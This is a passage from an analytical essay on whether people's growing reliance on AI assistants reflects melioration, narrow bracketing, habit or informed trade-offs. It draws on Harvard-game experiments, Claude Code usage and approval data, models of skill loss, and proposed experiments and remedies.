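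The study is suggestive but weak evidence of drift. It relies mostly on what staff said about themselves, and it had no comparison group without the system. Ehsan and colleagues also changed the system partway through, adding a display of coworkers' decisions and reasons in response to staff concerns, so the later months don't show what would have happened without this change.

### Usage logs

AI developers can see far more choices than experimenters can. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more did so in over 40%.

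The comparison is between newer and more experienced users, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run freely and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 stay but only 20 of the 80 do, the share of users who let it run freely rises from 20% to 43%, even though nobody has changed their behavior. Anthropic sees a gradual build-up of trust but acknowledges, in the passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that users may be adjusting the settings to suit them as they get to know the product. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

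Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Writing such a rule settles many future cases at once, so it differs from a slow accumulation of small choices. Someone who writes one has bracketed broadly and decided to delegate more, although an irritating series of prompts may well have led her to do so.

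In an experiment described in the same article, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Following local payoffs could produce this decline, because each check takes effort and almost never finds anything, but so could fatigue. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. That check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, so any later rise in unapproved actions will partly reflect Anthropic's choice of default.

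In contrast, data from Anthropic's chat product might mean that experience makes people delegate less. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were more likely to work through several versions with the AI and much less likely to hand it a task with a plain instruction. But Anthropic also notes that coding was moving from the chat product to Claude Code and similar tools. If experienced users moved the tasks they delegate outright to those tools, their remaining chats would look more collaborative even while their total delegation grew. Anthropic also warns that early users are self-selected and that the data omit everyone who has left.

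The user base as a whole does not drift steadily toward delegation either. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that automated use of the chat product, where the AI does the task with little user involvement, had overtaken collaborative use by August 2025 but had fallen behind again by November. These figures come from separate samples of a changing group of users, so they don't show how any one person's use changed. Even a very large sample may contain little about each person. Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, which is fewer than two sessions per person on average.

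Researchers can follow the same people over time. Stromberg, Lei and Wu tracked 26,811 Chinese pupils for 30 months to study AI use and exam scores, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, used records of 52,000 online chess players to see when they asked for AI feedback. Players asked far more often after successes than after failures, although feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse. Reviewing a success is presumably more pleasant, which fits a preference for immediate payoffs over later ones. But asking for feedback is not the same as delegating a task to AI.

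### Ordinary reasons for rising use

Even if a log showed the same person delegating more each month, she might have good reasons. The assistant may have improved, or she may have become better at using it. In Anthropic's March data, the share of successful conversations was three to four percentage points higher for longer-standing users after controlling for the type of task, though the AI itself judged which conversations succeeded.

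The manager may also be using AI for things she never did before. If she writes 20 messages a week herself and starts having AI write ten more in Portuguese, which she doesn't speak, her delegation level rises from zero to a third. She loses no practice, because she still writes 20 messages herself.

Rising use sometimes accompanies better learning. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* (190researchblog) describes an experiment in which students with free access to an AI tutor sent it shorter and more frequent messages as their understanding grew. They learned more than students with restricted access, who sent bursts of questions as soon as the tutor became available. These students were using the tutor to understand a text, whereas the chess button gave students the answer to the problem they were meant to practice. The kind of help people ask for may therefore matter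 more than how often they ask.

Use can rise even when earlier choices don't affect later ones. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants said how much of each task they would want to delegate, and their answers had no effect on the next task. The odds that they chose a stronger form of delegation still rose by a factor of 1.22 with each successive task (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45), which compounds to about 3.3 over six further tasks. Their trust did not show the same trend. The paper treats the result as exploratory and suggests learning, comfort or fatigue as causes. In *Tailored to you*, people found the chatbot more competent and more useful from session to session, whichever version they used. If familiarity alone makes an assistant seem better, delegation could grow even when people don't neglect its later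 drawbacks.

### An experiment that would test melioration

No published study appears to have tested melioration against its rivals in people's use of AI. Such a test could combine the Harvard game with a real task. Suppose participants check 400 short invoices for errors over several days, for a fixed sum, and can leave once they finish. On any invoice they may ask an AI that saves them ten seconds. Each request also adds a total of 20 seconds of waiting to the invoices that follow, whether or not they use AI on those. The experimenter changes only the averaging window:

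| Averaging window | Delay added to each later invoice | Total delay per request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 invoices | 4 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 20 invoices | 1 second | 20 seconds |
| 80 invoices | 0.25 seconds | 20 seconds |

Someone who always asks the AI ends up ten seconds slower per invoice than someone who never asks. Another group would have the same AI without any later delay. If people in the other groups ignore the delay completely, they should ask as often as this group. If they partly notice it, they should ask less often, and the difference should shrink as the window gets longer.

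A version of the task with the effects reversed, where each request adds ten seconds now and saves 20 later, would distinguish melioration from growing familiarity. People who choose by immediate effects should gradually use the AI less, even though using it would get them home sooner, while people who are simply growing comfortable with it should use it increasingly often.

The experiment also needs hidden skill probes. On a random tenth of invoices, the AI would be missing without warning, and on another tenth its answer would appear without a request. The researcher could then measure how fast each person currently works both with and without AI, not just with the option they chose, and compare changes in their AI use with changes in the speed difference. The probes would also reveal any real loss of skill on top of the artificial delay. Every group should get the same number of probes,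 since they give people practice and information.

Finally, different instructions could show why people neglect the delay:

| Why people ask too often | Told the delay per invoice | Told the total delay | Must decide a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't notice the delay | Fewer requests | Fewer requests | Little change |
| Each delay seems negligible | Little change | Fewer requests | Perhaps fewer |
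| They give in to temptation | Little change | Little change | Fewer requests |

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a researcher who is tempted by immediate payoffs and finds that resisting them takes effort. Another rival explanation is that people rely on AI knowing the consequences. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows that a fully informed decision-maker may adopt AI even though it lowers productivity in the long run, if the early gains are large enough. This explanation is weak when the whole loss arrives within an hour or so. In that case, informed participants who value their time should rarely ask AI for help.

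They should ask the AI near the end, though, because most of the delay would then fall after the last invoice. With a window of 80, even a perfect maximizer would use the AI for the final 40 invoices, so the researcher should compare the groups before then.

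## Is growing reliance a mistake or a reasonable choice?

A person can lose a skill by relying on AI without having made a mistake. She may have drawn the right conclusion from misleading experience, decided that the gain was worth the loss, or had no further use for the skill. Her employer may have made the choice for her. Each of these is an alternative to melioration as an explanation of rising AI use.

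### What an ideal learner would conclude

The students who played the Harvard game for Sims and colleagues earned far less than the best strategy would have paid. To judge whether that was unreasonable, the researchers worked out what a perfect reasoner would have believed after seeing the same rewards. Their ideal learner forgets nothing and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. At the start it doesn't know:

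- how many past choices affect the reward (every number from 0 to 10 is equally likely);
- which sequences of past choices have the same effect;
- how often each button pays in each situation.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible sequences. Ten presses on two buttons can come in 1,024 orders. Only the number of presses on the button that is better in the long run matters, so there are just 11 distinct situations, but the learner has to discover this. It starts out inclined to treat a new sequence like ones it has already seen, and otherwise rules nothing out.

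Sims and colleagues gave this learner each student's choices and rewards. For roughly the first 200 trials, the most likely hypothesis was that past choices didn't affect rewards, and even after 800 trials the evidence for the true window of ten choices was inconclusive. Halfway through, about half of the students had seen rewards that would have led an ideal learner to conclude that always pressing the tempting button earned the most in the long run. Students whose experience favored the better button later pressed it more. For most of the session, the correlation between the learner's estimate and a student's next 100 choices was between 0.5 and 0.9.

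The game misleads players who compare the buttons by trying both. Suppose a player picks a button at random each time, so that about five of her last ten presses were on the better one. By the game's formulas, the tempting button then pays two times in three and the better button one time in three. These rates are the reverse of what she would get by sticking to one button, since the tempting button pays one time in three if she always presses it, and the better button pays two times in three if she always presses that. Pressing the better button more often doesn't correct the impression. If she presses it three times in four, the tempting button pays 83% of the time and the better one 50%.

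Sims and colleagues calculated that an ideal learner who chose at random would need more than 20,000 trials, or nearly 24 hours in the laboratory, to find out which strategy is better. An ideal learner who repeated the previous choice three times in four could find out in about the time the students had, because runs of the same choice show where each strategy leads. But nothing in the game suggests doing this. Another possible explanation of why impulsive people choose the tempting button more is that they switch more often, and so get worse evidence.

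In the invented example, the manager's results would also mislead her. If she uses AI for every other task, her AI-assisted tasks bring 8 points each and her unaided ones 5, so she would naturally expect 8 points a task from using AI for everything. But she would then get no practice, and each task would bring only 5 points, while doing everything unaided would bring 6. To find this out, she would have to work one way until her level of practice settled, and then do the same the other way. If her skill depends on the last several months, the test would take months, and it might show that the assistant does no harm, so she could reasonably decide not to run it.

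This analysis also weakens one argument for melioration. An ideal learner does better with a short averaging window, because cutting it from ten choices to five speeds up learning about a hundredfold. So the fact that people in the coin experiments also chose better with a short window need not mean that they neglected thinly spread losses. Telling people the rule would distinguish the two accounts, since someone who lacked only information should then maximize. According to Sims and colleagues, several experiments have given subjects such information, which helped but never eliminated melioration. Warry, Remington and Sonuga-Barke suspected that some people at least occasionally choose immediate gratification despite knowing better.

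The analysis has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Their learner gives weight to strange hypotheses, whereas people tend to expect straight-line relationships, which the game has. The researchers also judged the students' choices by what the students had seen and didn't assess whether they had explored well. When 24 copies of the learner played the game themselves, they also came to favor the tempting button, but they explored by a rule of thumb. Exploring is more worthwhile when the answer will be useful for longer. A student with half an hour left has little reason to experiment, while the manager may have decades of email ahead of her.

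The objection is therefore a strong reason not to call such users irrational, but a weaker reason to deny that they overrely. Even an ideal learner can overrely on AI, because the later effects count even if no one could have discovered them. The objection also applies less to people who already know about the harm. Sims and colleagues say that their results don't show whether smoking is rational, since many smokers know the risks. The chess students who complained of their own overuse were in much the same position.

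### Is melioration defined well enough to test?

The psychologist John Staddon argued in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice* (1992) that rational choice theory is too flexible, but that melioration is poorly defined and refers only to the recent past.

Melioration doesn't specify how far back "recent" payoffs go. Gallistel, in *Deconstructing law of effect*, calls the interval over which payoffs are averaged a particularly vexing problem. The wider the interval, the more slowly a subject should adjust when payoffs change. A researcher who picks the interval after seeing the data can therefore fit either a quick shift toward AI or a slow one.

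Melioration also has a gap that matters more for AI. The theory says people compare the local reinforcement rates of two options, but it doesn't specify the rate for an option they have stopped using. If the manager hasn't written an email for a year, the local rate of writing could depend on her current speed, which she hasn't observed, or on the speed she remembers. Huang and Vishnoi's model uses the current value, so each loss of skill leads to more delegation. If she goes by memory, a decline she hasn't observed can't lead her to delegate more. Staddon later took something like the second view. In *On Choice and the Law of Effect* (2014), he proposes models in which an animal performs whichever response is strongest, while the others stay "silent" and keep their strength. He also argues that response strength must reflect more than the immediate past. If people work this way, the manager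 might go back to writing as soon as the assistant got worse, and only then discover how slow she had become.

Herrnstein made the opposite complaint, that defenders of rational choice can explain any self-destructive act by inventing a taste for it, much as astronomers once added epicycles to save their picture of the planets. He admitted that reinforcement theorists can do the same by inferring what is rewarding from what an animal does. Sims and colleagues similarly point out that a theory in which people maximize but hardly care about the future is hard to distinguish from melioration.

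Herrnstein answered the objection that his tasks were too complicated for people to maximize by saying that few decisions in ordinary life are simpler. If so little complexity defeats our tendency to maximize, the tendency must be fragile. He also described an experiment in which two pigeons started out getting food at close to the best possible rate. They hadn't discovered the strategy that achieved this; it was left over from the previous phase of the experiment. One of their two food sources needed only an occasional visit, but over several weeks of daily sessions the birds spent more and more time on it, and the amount of food they got fell almost steadily. By following the matching law, they lost more than a third of their food, and they still didn't return to the better strategy.

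Staddon's charge seems right about usage logs, because almost any rise in delegation is compatible with melioration when there is no agreed averaging interval or measure of payoff. It is weaker against the coin experiments, in which the experimenters set the payoffs and one option was better on every choice. In those experiments, averaging over a longer or shorter period changes how fast a meliorator should drift, but usually not in which direction.

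### Accepting the loss knowingly

Caosun and Aral don't assume that anyone neglects anything. In their model, a decision-maker who foresees every later effect chooses the share u of a worker's tasks to do with AI. If S is the worker's skill, output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is the work she does herself. In the second, α is what AI contributes whoever uses it, β measures how much its contribution depends on her skill, and γ reflects the fact that people delegate the easiest tasks first. Skill changes according to

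dS/dt = κ · Smax · (1 − u) − κS

so at a constant u it settles at Smax(1 − u). A person who does half her work with AI ends up with half her potential skill.

The decision-maker maximizes total output over time, discounted at a steady rate δ a year. When β = 1, the best choice is

u = [α − κ · Smax / (δ + κ)] / 2γ

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The fraction inside the brackets is the price of lost skill. It falls as δ rises, so impatient decision-makers use more AI.

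The table applies these formulas to a worker who starts with full skill, using values from the paper's illustrations (γ = 1, κ = 0.3, Smax = 1) and setting α = 1. The worker discounts the future at 10% a year. The manager, who expects to stay about three years, discounts it at 33%.

| | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12.5% | 26% |
| Change in output at first | +11% | +19% |
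| Years until output falls below its old level | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Final skill | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Final change in output | −1.6% | −6.9% |
| Total value to the worker, in years of output | +0.16 | −0.03 |

When the worker decides, she ends up slightly less productive than before AI, but she accepts this because she values the early gains more than the later loss. Someone who didn't discount the future wouldn't use the assistant in this example. When the manager decides, the worker ends up worse off, by her own reckoning, than if AI had never arrived. Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for this outcome. It can't happen to a fully informed worker who chooses for herself, because she could choose not to use AI.

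The trap can also arise when the firm and the worker are equally patient, if the skill is worth something to the worker outside the firm. It may help her get another job, or she may value understanding things on her own, and the firm ignores these benefits. In the example above, a firm that discounts at 10% would choose the worker's 12.5%. Even that leaves her worse off if each unit of skill is worth more than a sixth as much to her outside the job as in it. Caosun and Aral expect a software engineer in a city with many employers to resist losing skill more strongly than an engineer in a company town.

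A manager who chooses heavy AI use for a worker may correctly weigh everything that matters to him while someone else bears part of the loss. This differs from an internality, where the loss falls on the person who chooses. Telling the manager about the loss again would not change his choice. Some cases are mixed. For example, a worker who needs a promotion this year may choose the same heavy use that her manager would have chosen for her.

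Rising AI use alone doesn't show which problem a workplace has. When β = 1, the informed decision-maker picks a level of use on the first day and keeps it, so use doesn't drift. But if AI partly replaces skill (β < 1), the best level of use rises as skill falls, so even a fully informed person would delegate more over time. The model is limited by its assumption that AI use always reduces skill on balance, and it omits new skills, such as judging AI output, that a worker might gain in exchange.

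### Is the lost skill worth keeping?

The manager may never again need to write her own email. People have given up many skills to tools without regret, and some tools didn't weaken the skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. The paper treats it as an open question whether generative AI will follow this pattern. Delegating routine tasks can also, in principle, free workers for more creative and strategic ones, as *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes.

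The objection gets stronger as AI improves. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who has no skill left and delegates everything has an expected loss of 0.25 per task when the AI's skill is 0.5, but only 0.01 when it is 0.9. Avoiding such a small loss may not justify years of practice.

However, an average loss of 0.01 can mean very different things. It could mean that every task comes out at a quality of 0.9, or that 99 tasks in 100 are perfect and one is worthless. The model treats these as equal. In the second case, a person who has kept her skill might spot the worthless result and redo it, while one who has lost it would pass it on. This hardly matters for a status update, but it could matter a great deal for a contract. (If another AI can catch the error, her skill is less useful here too.)

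The figure also assumes that AI is always available. A person with no skill has a loss of 1 on any task she must do alone. If she has to work alone on one task in a hundred, her average loss with the better AI roughly doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02 (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1). Relearning may also be slow. At the rate Caosun and Aral use for illustration, a worker who stops using AI needs about 2.3 years to recover half of the missing skill.

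A skill may also be useful mainly for learning the next one. A senior lawyer may not need to draft routine letters, but a junior may learn from drafting them what to look for in a difficult case. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that programmers and students who delegated their work entirely to AI lost conceptual understanding. A single skill variable can't represent how one skill helps a person learn another. Caosun and Aral warn that a firm whose juniors never develop may later have nobody to fill its mid-level roles.

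Finally, people value being able to do things, and chess is the clearest example. The button in the training experiment found better moves than any of the students could, so under that model they had almost nothing to gain from learning, but they wanted to play well themselves.

These reasons matter more for some skills and people than for others. If the manager considered them all and still preferred to let her email-writing skills decline, melioration would have led her to a reasonable outcome by luck.

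### Telling the rival explanations apart

Even when the loss is real and unwanted, melioration is only one possible cause. The competing explanations differ most clearly in what would make a person use AI less.

| Explanation | AI use should fall when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Melioration | AI's immediate advantage shrinks | Strong in coin games, indirect for AI |
| Delay discounting | People decide about later tasks instead of the present one | Some signs among chess students |
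| Habit | The usual cue disappears, even if AI is as good as ever | Use that rises without a rising benefit |
| Misplaced trust | People learn how often AI is wrong | A survey, but use also rose with a reliable tool |
| Outside pressure | Deadlines ease or evaluations look further ahead | Accounts from a cancer clinic |

Delay discounting is the closest rival. Herrnstein argued that people discount hyperbolically, which in its simplest form means

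value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

This single rule can produce all three answers to his lottery questions. With a k of 0.2 per week, $115 in a week is worth about $96 now, so $100 now looks better. If both payments are delayed by another year, the $100 is worth $8.77 now and the $115 is worth $9.91, so the preference reverses. A payment of $140,000 in a year is still worth over $12,000 now.

A person who discounts this way would choose less AI for next month's email than for the one she is writing now, while a meliorator who doesn't see the later effect would choose the same amount for both. Discounting explains the coin games poorly, because most people still chose wrongly when impatience would have helped them. It explains the chess results better, because students knew they were overusing the button. The theories aren't wholly independent, though, since much of the evidence for hyperbolic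 discounting comes from experiments that assume the matching law.

Habit means that people repeat what they have done before in the same situation, however well it works now. If the assistant became slow, a meliorating manager would write more of her own email, while one acting from habit would keep relying on the assistant for some time. The staff at the cancer clinic seemed to respond to results, since they questioned the AI's plans mostly in complex cases. But the chess students asked for more help even as they improved, and in another experiment people delegated more from task to task, although their choices didn't affect later tasks. Habit or growing familiarity fits these findings at least as well as melioration does.

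If people overrely on AI because they trust it too much, their mistake is about the AI and not about their own future. In a survey described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 uses of generative AI, and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey can't show whether that confidence was misplaced, since checking less is sensible when the AI is good at the task. Trust in the AI's accuracy also can't explain why reliance rose in the chess experiment, where the tool stayed the same and reliably gave strong moves.

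People may instead be wrong about speed. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioral study, found that tasks done with AI can feel shorter because they take less effort. If so, some users who think they are saving time aren't, and a clock on the screen should make them delegate less. But users who seem to misjudge time may be correctly judging that AI saves them effort, so a researcher testing for melioration would have to measure both time and effort.

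Outside pressure is probably most important at work. The larger caseload at the cancer clinic would have made it hard for staff to return to the old pace, and competition could do the same to a self-employed person whose rivals answer clients within the hour. To isolate the employer's influence, Caosun and Aral propose an experiment that randomly assigns managers either short-term bonuses or multi-year targets. If pressure explains heavy use, workers whose managers have short-term bonuses should use more AI and lose more skill, but only where AI's long-run benefit is doubtful.

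The evidence favors different explanations in different cases. At the clinic, the effect of caseload pressure is hard to separate from any change in the staff's own preferences. The chess students had no employer, used a reliable tool and knew they were overusing it, so the remaining explanations are temptation, habit and the thought that one more click wouldn't matter. The coin games, where players didn't notice the harm, are a better guide to cases like the manager's, where the user gets no sign that her own work has changed. But the evidence for unnoticed harm in such cases comes almost entirely from tasks without AI.

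## Does judging choices together reduce the drift?

If the manager delegates too much because the later harm from each email seems negligible, considering a few hundred emails together should lead her to delegate less. This remedy can help only if she doesn't already think that way and has some idea of how much each delegated email harms her later. Experiments suggest that most people bracket narrowly, but that a hint isn't enough to change their choices.

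### How common is narrow bracketing?

Narrow bracketing is easiest to detect when it makes people give up money and get nothing in return. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a pair of decisions in 1981 where this happens, and Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with the amounts below. Participants saw both decisions on one sheet and knew that the experimenters would add the results.

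- Decision 1: choose A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- Decision 2: choose C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people are cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a loss, so they like A and D. The combined results show why this is a mistake:

| Choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain £2.40 | Lose £7.60 |
| B and C | Gain £2.50 | Lose £7.50 |

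Choosing B and C gives the same gamble as choosing A and D, plus ten pence. Economists call A and D a dominated choice, because nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to make it.

When participants played for these small amounts, 28% chose A and D. With imaginary stakes a hundred times larger, about 60% did. Rabin and Weizsäcker then listed the four possible combinations and asked people to pick one. Nobody in the laboratory picked A and D, and in a survey of the US public the share fell from 66% to 6%. In another of their examples, it fell only from 50% to 29%, which they could not explain. They estimate that people bracketed narrowly in about 89% of decisions, although the estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk. More educated people did not make significantly fewer dominated choices.

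Someone who picks A and D is clearly not bracketing broadly, but someone who picks another combination could be bracketing either way. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, therefore designed tests that a narrow bracketer can fail too. In one task, which Ellis and Freeman describe in the 2021 version of their paper, subjects had ten tokens to divide between assets A and B, and another 16 to divide between C and D. One roll of a die determined what each token paid:

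| Asset | Die shows 1 to 3 | Die shows 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $1.20 |
| C | $1.00 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1.00 |

A narrow bracketer who dislikes risk splits the second budget evenly, with eight tokens on C and eight on D, so that it pays $8 whatever the die shows. If she also splits the first budget evenly, she gets $13 or $14 in total. A broad bracketer who dislikes risk puts all ten tokens of the first budget on B, which pays more per token. She then offsets the risk by putting 14 tokens on C and two on D, and gets $14 in total for certain.

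Ellis and Freeman ran three experiments, in which people invested tokens, divided money between other people, or shopped for imaginary fruit. Between 40% and 43% of subjects made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 16% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. Many fit neither, because the tests are strict. When Ellis and Freeman looked for the model that best predicted each subject's choices, it was narrow bracketing for 74% of subjects and broad bracketing for 13%.

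Broad bracketing was more common in the shopping experiment, perhaps because shopping is familiar and the experimenters had fixed how much each basket was worth. In all the experiments, few people fell between broad and narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may not know how to combine the choices, may not realize that doing so would benefit them, or may be saving effort. If people tend either to see the connection between choices or to miss it, a good display should change some users' behavior a lot and leave others' unchanged. The players who received forecasts of their earnings in the Harvard game divided roughly this way.

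Choosing A in these tasks did not change what C and D would pay, so the subjects only had to add up the numbers in front of them. The manager's task is harder in this respect, because the manager must first discover that there is something to add. Rabin and Weizsäcker also nearly eliminated the problem only by doing the addition for their subjects, which nobody can yet do for a year of delegated email.

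### Telling people about the later cost

In the last of the money-machine experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues told some people about the internality. They used the version that had produced the most melioration, in which one option always paid two seconds sooner but choosing it slowed down payoffs from both. One group of 12 received no hint, a second group of 12 read that choosing one option repeatedly might speed up or slow down payoffs from one or both, and a third group of 12 learned which option sped up payoffs from both and which slowed them down.

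| Hint | Choices of the tempting option, final third | People close to the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 0 of 12 |
| Vague | 73% | 1 of 12 |
| Explicit | 40% | 3 of 12 |

The explicit hint cut tempting choices by more than half, but the best strategy was to make almost none. Two people who received it still meliorated. The vague hint lost much of its effect during the session. People who had read it chose the tempting option 58% of the time in the first two thirds and 73% in the last third.

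Several people in the two hint groups could afterward state a reasonable rule that they had broken on more than a quarter of their late choices. When the experimenters asked why they had ignored the instructions, some had no clear answer. Others said they had not fully believed the instructions, or that their results had made them doubtful. Their doubt is understandable, because the tempting option did pay sooner each time they tried it. Herrnstein and his coauthors disagreed about whether the experiment supported ignorance or temptation as the explanation.

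Another possible reason is that the explicit hint gave the direction of the later effect but not its size. Subjects still had to add up the small delays that followed each choice, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if they knew the total.

A general warning that AI may weaken people's skills is most like the vague hint. It doesn't specify which skills, by how much or after how many uses, and the next time a user asks AI for a draft, they will probably get a good one in less than a minute. If the coin experiment is a guide, the warning will have some effect at first and then less.

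### Showing people where their choices have led

Herrnstein and colleagues also showed half of the 64 subjects in their first experiment an arrow whose position indicated the share of their recent choices that had gone to the right-hand hopper. This share determined what the coins were worth, but nobody told the subjects what moved the arrow.

The arrow had no significant effect in the second half of the session. With a window of six choices, the maximization index averaged 0.85 with the arrow and 0.77 without it. With a window of 20, it was 0.67 in both groups. If the arrow helped at all, it helped people with the six-choice window, who needed it less because their choices affected their payoffs sooner.

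Other cues have worked better. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, studied cues to the state of a task, which is the condition a person's earlier choices have left it in. Cues that matched the state in an obvious way helped people resist short-term rewards and find a better strategy. The arrow also showed the state, but people had to work out what it measured and how that related to the coins.

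Simplifying the payoffs can also help people learn to maximize, as Stillwell and Tunney (2009) found in *Melioration behaviour in the Harvard game*. Their players even learned to switch to the tempting option near the end, as a perfect maximizer would. A player who had only learned to resist temptation would have had no reason to switch, so these players must have understood something about how the payoffs worked. Stillwell and Tunney conclude that people meliorate in this game because the payoffs are hard to learn, not because they are impulsive. That conclusion applies less well to the chess students, who knew that looking up moves was bad practice.

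More information can also make choices worse. In *You don't want to know what you're missing*, Otto and Love (2010) told people after each choice what the other option would have paid. This made them much worse at maximizing their long-term gains, because it drew attention to the immediate advantage of the short-term option.

The same mistake would be easy to make with an AI assistant. Suppose the manager finishes an email by hand and then sees a message that AI could have written it in one minute. The message may be accurate, but it compares the two ways of working only for that email. A running total of the minutes AI has saved her covers a longer period but still leaves out the later drawback, so it would probably encourage her to delegate more.

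### Showing use and showing its effect

The closest equivalent of the arrow would be a weekly record of how many tasks the manager delegated. She may not know the number, because she never chose it. Herrnstein and colleagues observe that people hear a lot from coworkers and family about how many evenings they spend at the office, but much less about how close they are to a drinking problem. A weekly record would make delegation as visible as evenings at the office, but it would not show her whether delegating 60% is too much.

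The invented example of the manager's tasks can show how different measures would behave. An unaided task is again worth 4 + 2s points and an AI-assisted one 5 + 6s, where s is the share of recent tasks she did herself. Let "recent" now mean the last 100 tasks instead of the last ten. Suppose she does ten tasks a week and switches from using no AI to using it for everything:

| Time since the switch | Tasks delegated that week | Value of an unaided test task | Total points so far | Total if she had not switched |
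|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 100% | 5 | 477 | 300 |
| 10 weeks | 100% | 4 | 803 | 600 |
| 20 weeks | 100% | 4 | 1,303 | 1,200 |
| 40 weeks | 100% | 4 | 2,303 | 2,400 |

Her recorded AI use is the same every week. As with the shorter window, her results are reassuring at first, and her total now stays ahead for about 30 weeks. Only the unaided test gives an early warning, because the value of a task done without AI falls from 6 points before she switched to 5 after five weeks.

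A broad bracket can therefore still be too short. Neth and colleagues faced this problem with the Harvard game, so they used forecasts of at least 20 choices, the shortest period over which the best strategy always beat every alternative. They also stopped telling players how much they would have won with perfect play from the start, since this may have suggested that it was too late to recover. For an AI user, "two months of regular practice would probably restore your speed" might be more useful, if true, than "you would be faster if you had never started".

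A falling test score does not prove that she overrelies on AI. At the best mix in the example, with AI on 37.5% of tasks, an unaided task is worth 5.25 points, down from 6 before she used any AI. She accepts that loss because the assistance is worth more. The test also doesn't measure the larger loss in this example, the fall in her AI-assisted tasks from 11 points to 5. She would have to compare her AI-assisted work on similar tasks over time to detect it, and improvements in the assistant could hide the decline.

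Unaided tests would be most useful where the finished work reveals little about the person's skill. Yao points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output even when one practices with the AI's help and the other lets the AI do the practice. Counting their requests might not distinguish them either, since a request for an explanation counts the same as a request for a complete answer. Yao cites a 2026 MIT committee that suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main assessment prohibits it.

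Unlike a private test, which only gives the manager information, an exam of this kind also gives students a reason to practice now. It is unclear how much this incentive contributes. Yao notes that programming contest records don't show whether people practiced differently because they expected a test without AI or would have practiced that way anyway.

Small losses would be hard to detect with a few tests. Suppose the manager takes eight minutes to write an average email, with a standard deviation of four minutes, and has become 10% slower. She would need to time about 200 emails before the change and 200 after it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If her average time had doubled, four emails from each period would be enough. Occasional self-tests can reveal a serious decline but can't rule out a mild one. A service that reported monthly changes in "your unaided skill" to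 the nearest percent would mostly report noise. Pooling results from many users would give a better estimate of the average loss, but not of the manager's own loss.

### Putting a cost next to the choice

One can build the later loss into the current choice instead of asking people to think about many choices. In the original invented example, with a window of ten tasks, delegating a task loses the manager 3.5 points later if she is at the best mix. Suppose she lost 3.5 points immediately each time she used AI. She would then use it only while its immediate advantage of 1 + 4s points exceeded 3.5, and would settle at s = 0.625, which is the best mix. She would get there by melioration, without bracketing broadly or thinking about the future.

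A real price can change how people use AI as well as how often. *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (Wang and Lee, 2026) analyzed more than 1.8 million prompts from the image generators Midjourney and BlueWillow. Midjourney's users faced a cost after it ended its free trial, and Wang and Lee compared the change in their behavior with the change on BlueWillow over the same period.

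Wang and Lee distinguish two ways of searching for a good image. A user can ask the system for more random variations and hope for a lucky one, or can guide it by rewriting the prompt. After the free trial ended, Midjourney users asked for fewer random variations and guided the system more, although guiding it sometimes cost more. They wrote more precise prompts and used random variations mainly in later stages, once they had narrowed down what they wanted. Wang and Lee attribute the shift to a desire for control, since saving money would not explain it.

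Yao summarizes this as what happens when users can see what their use costs, but Midjourney also began charging them, and a charge may also drive away casual users. The study is therefore weak evidence about what a free weekly usage report would do. It also didn't measure what people could do without the tool, only how they searched and what images they got. Writing a better prompt takes more thought than clicking for another variation, but it doesn't give users practice at drawing.

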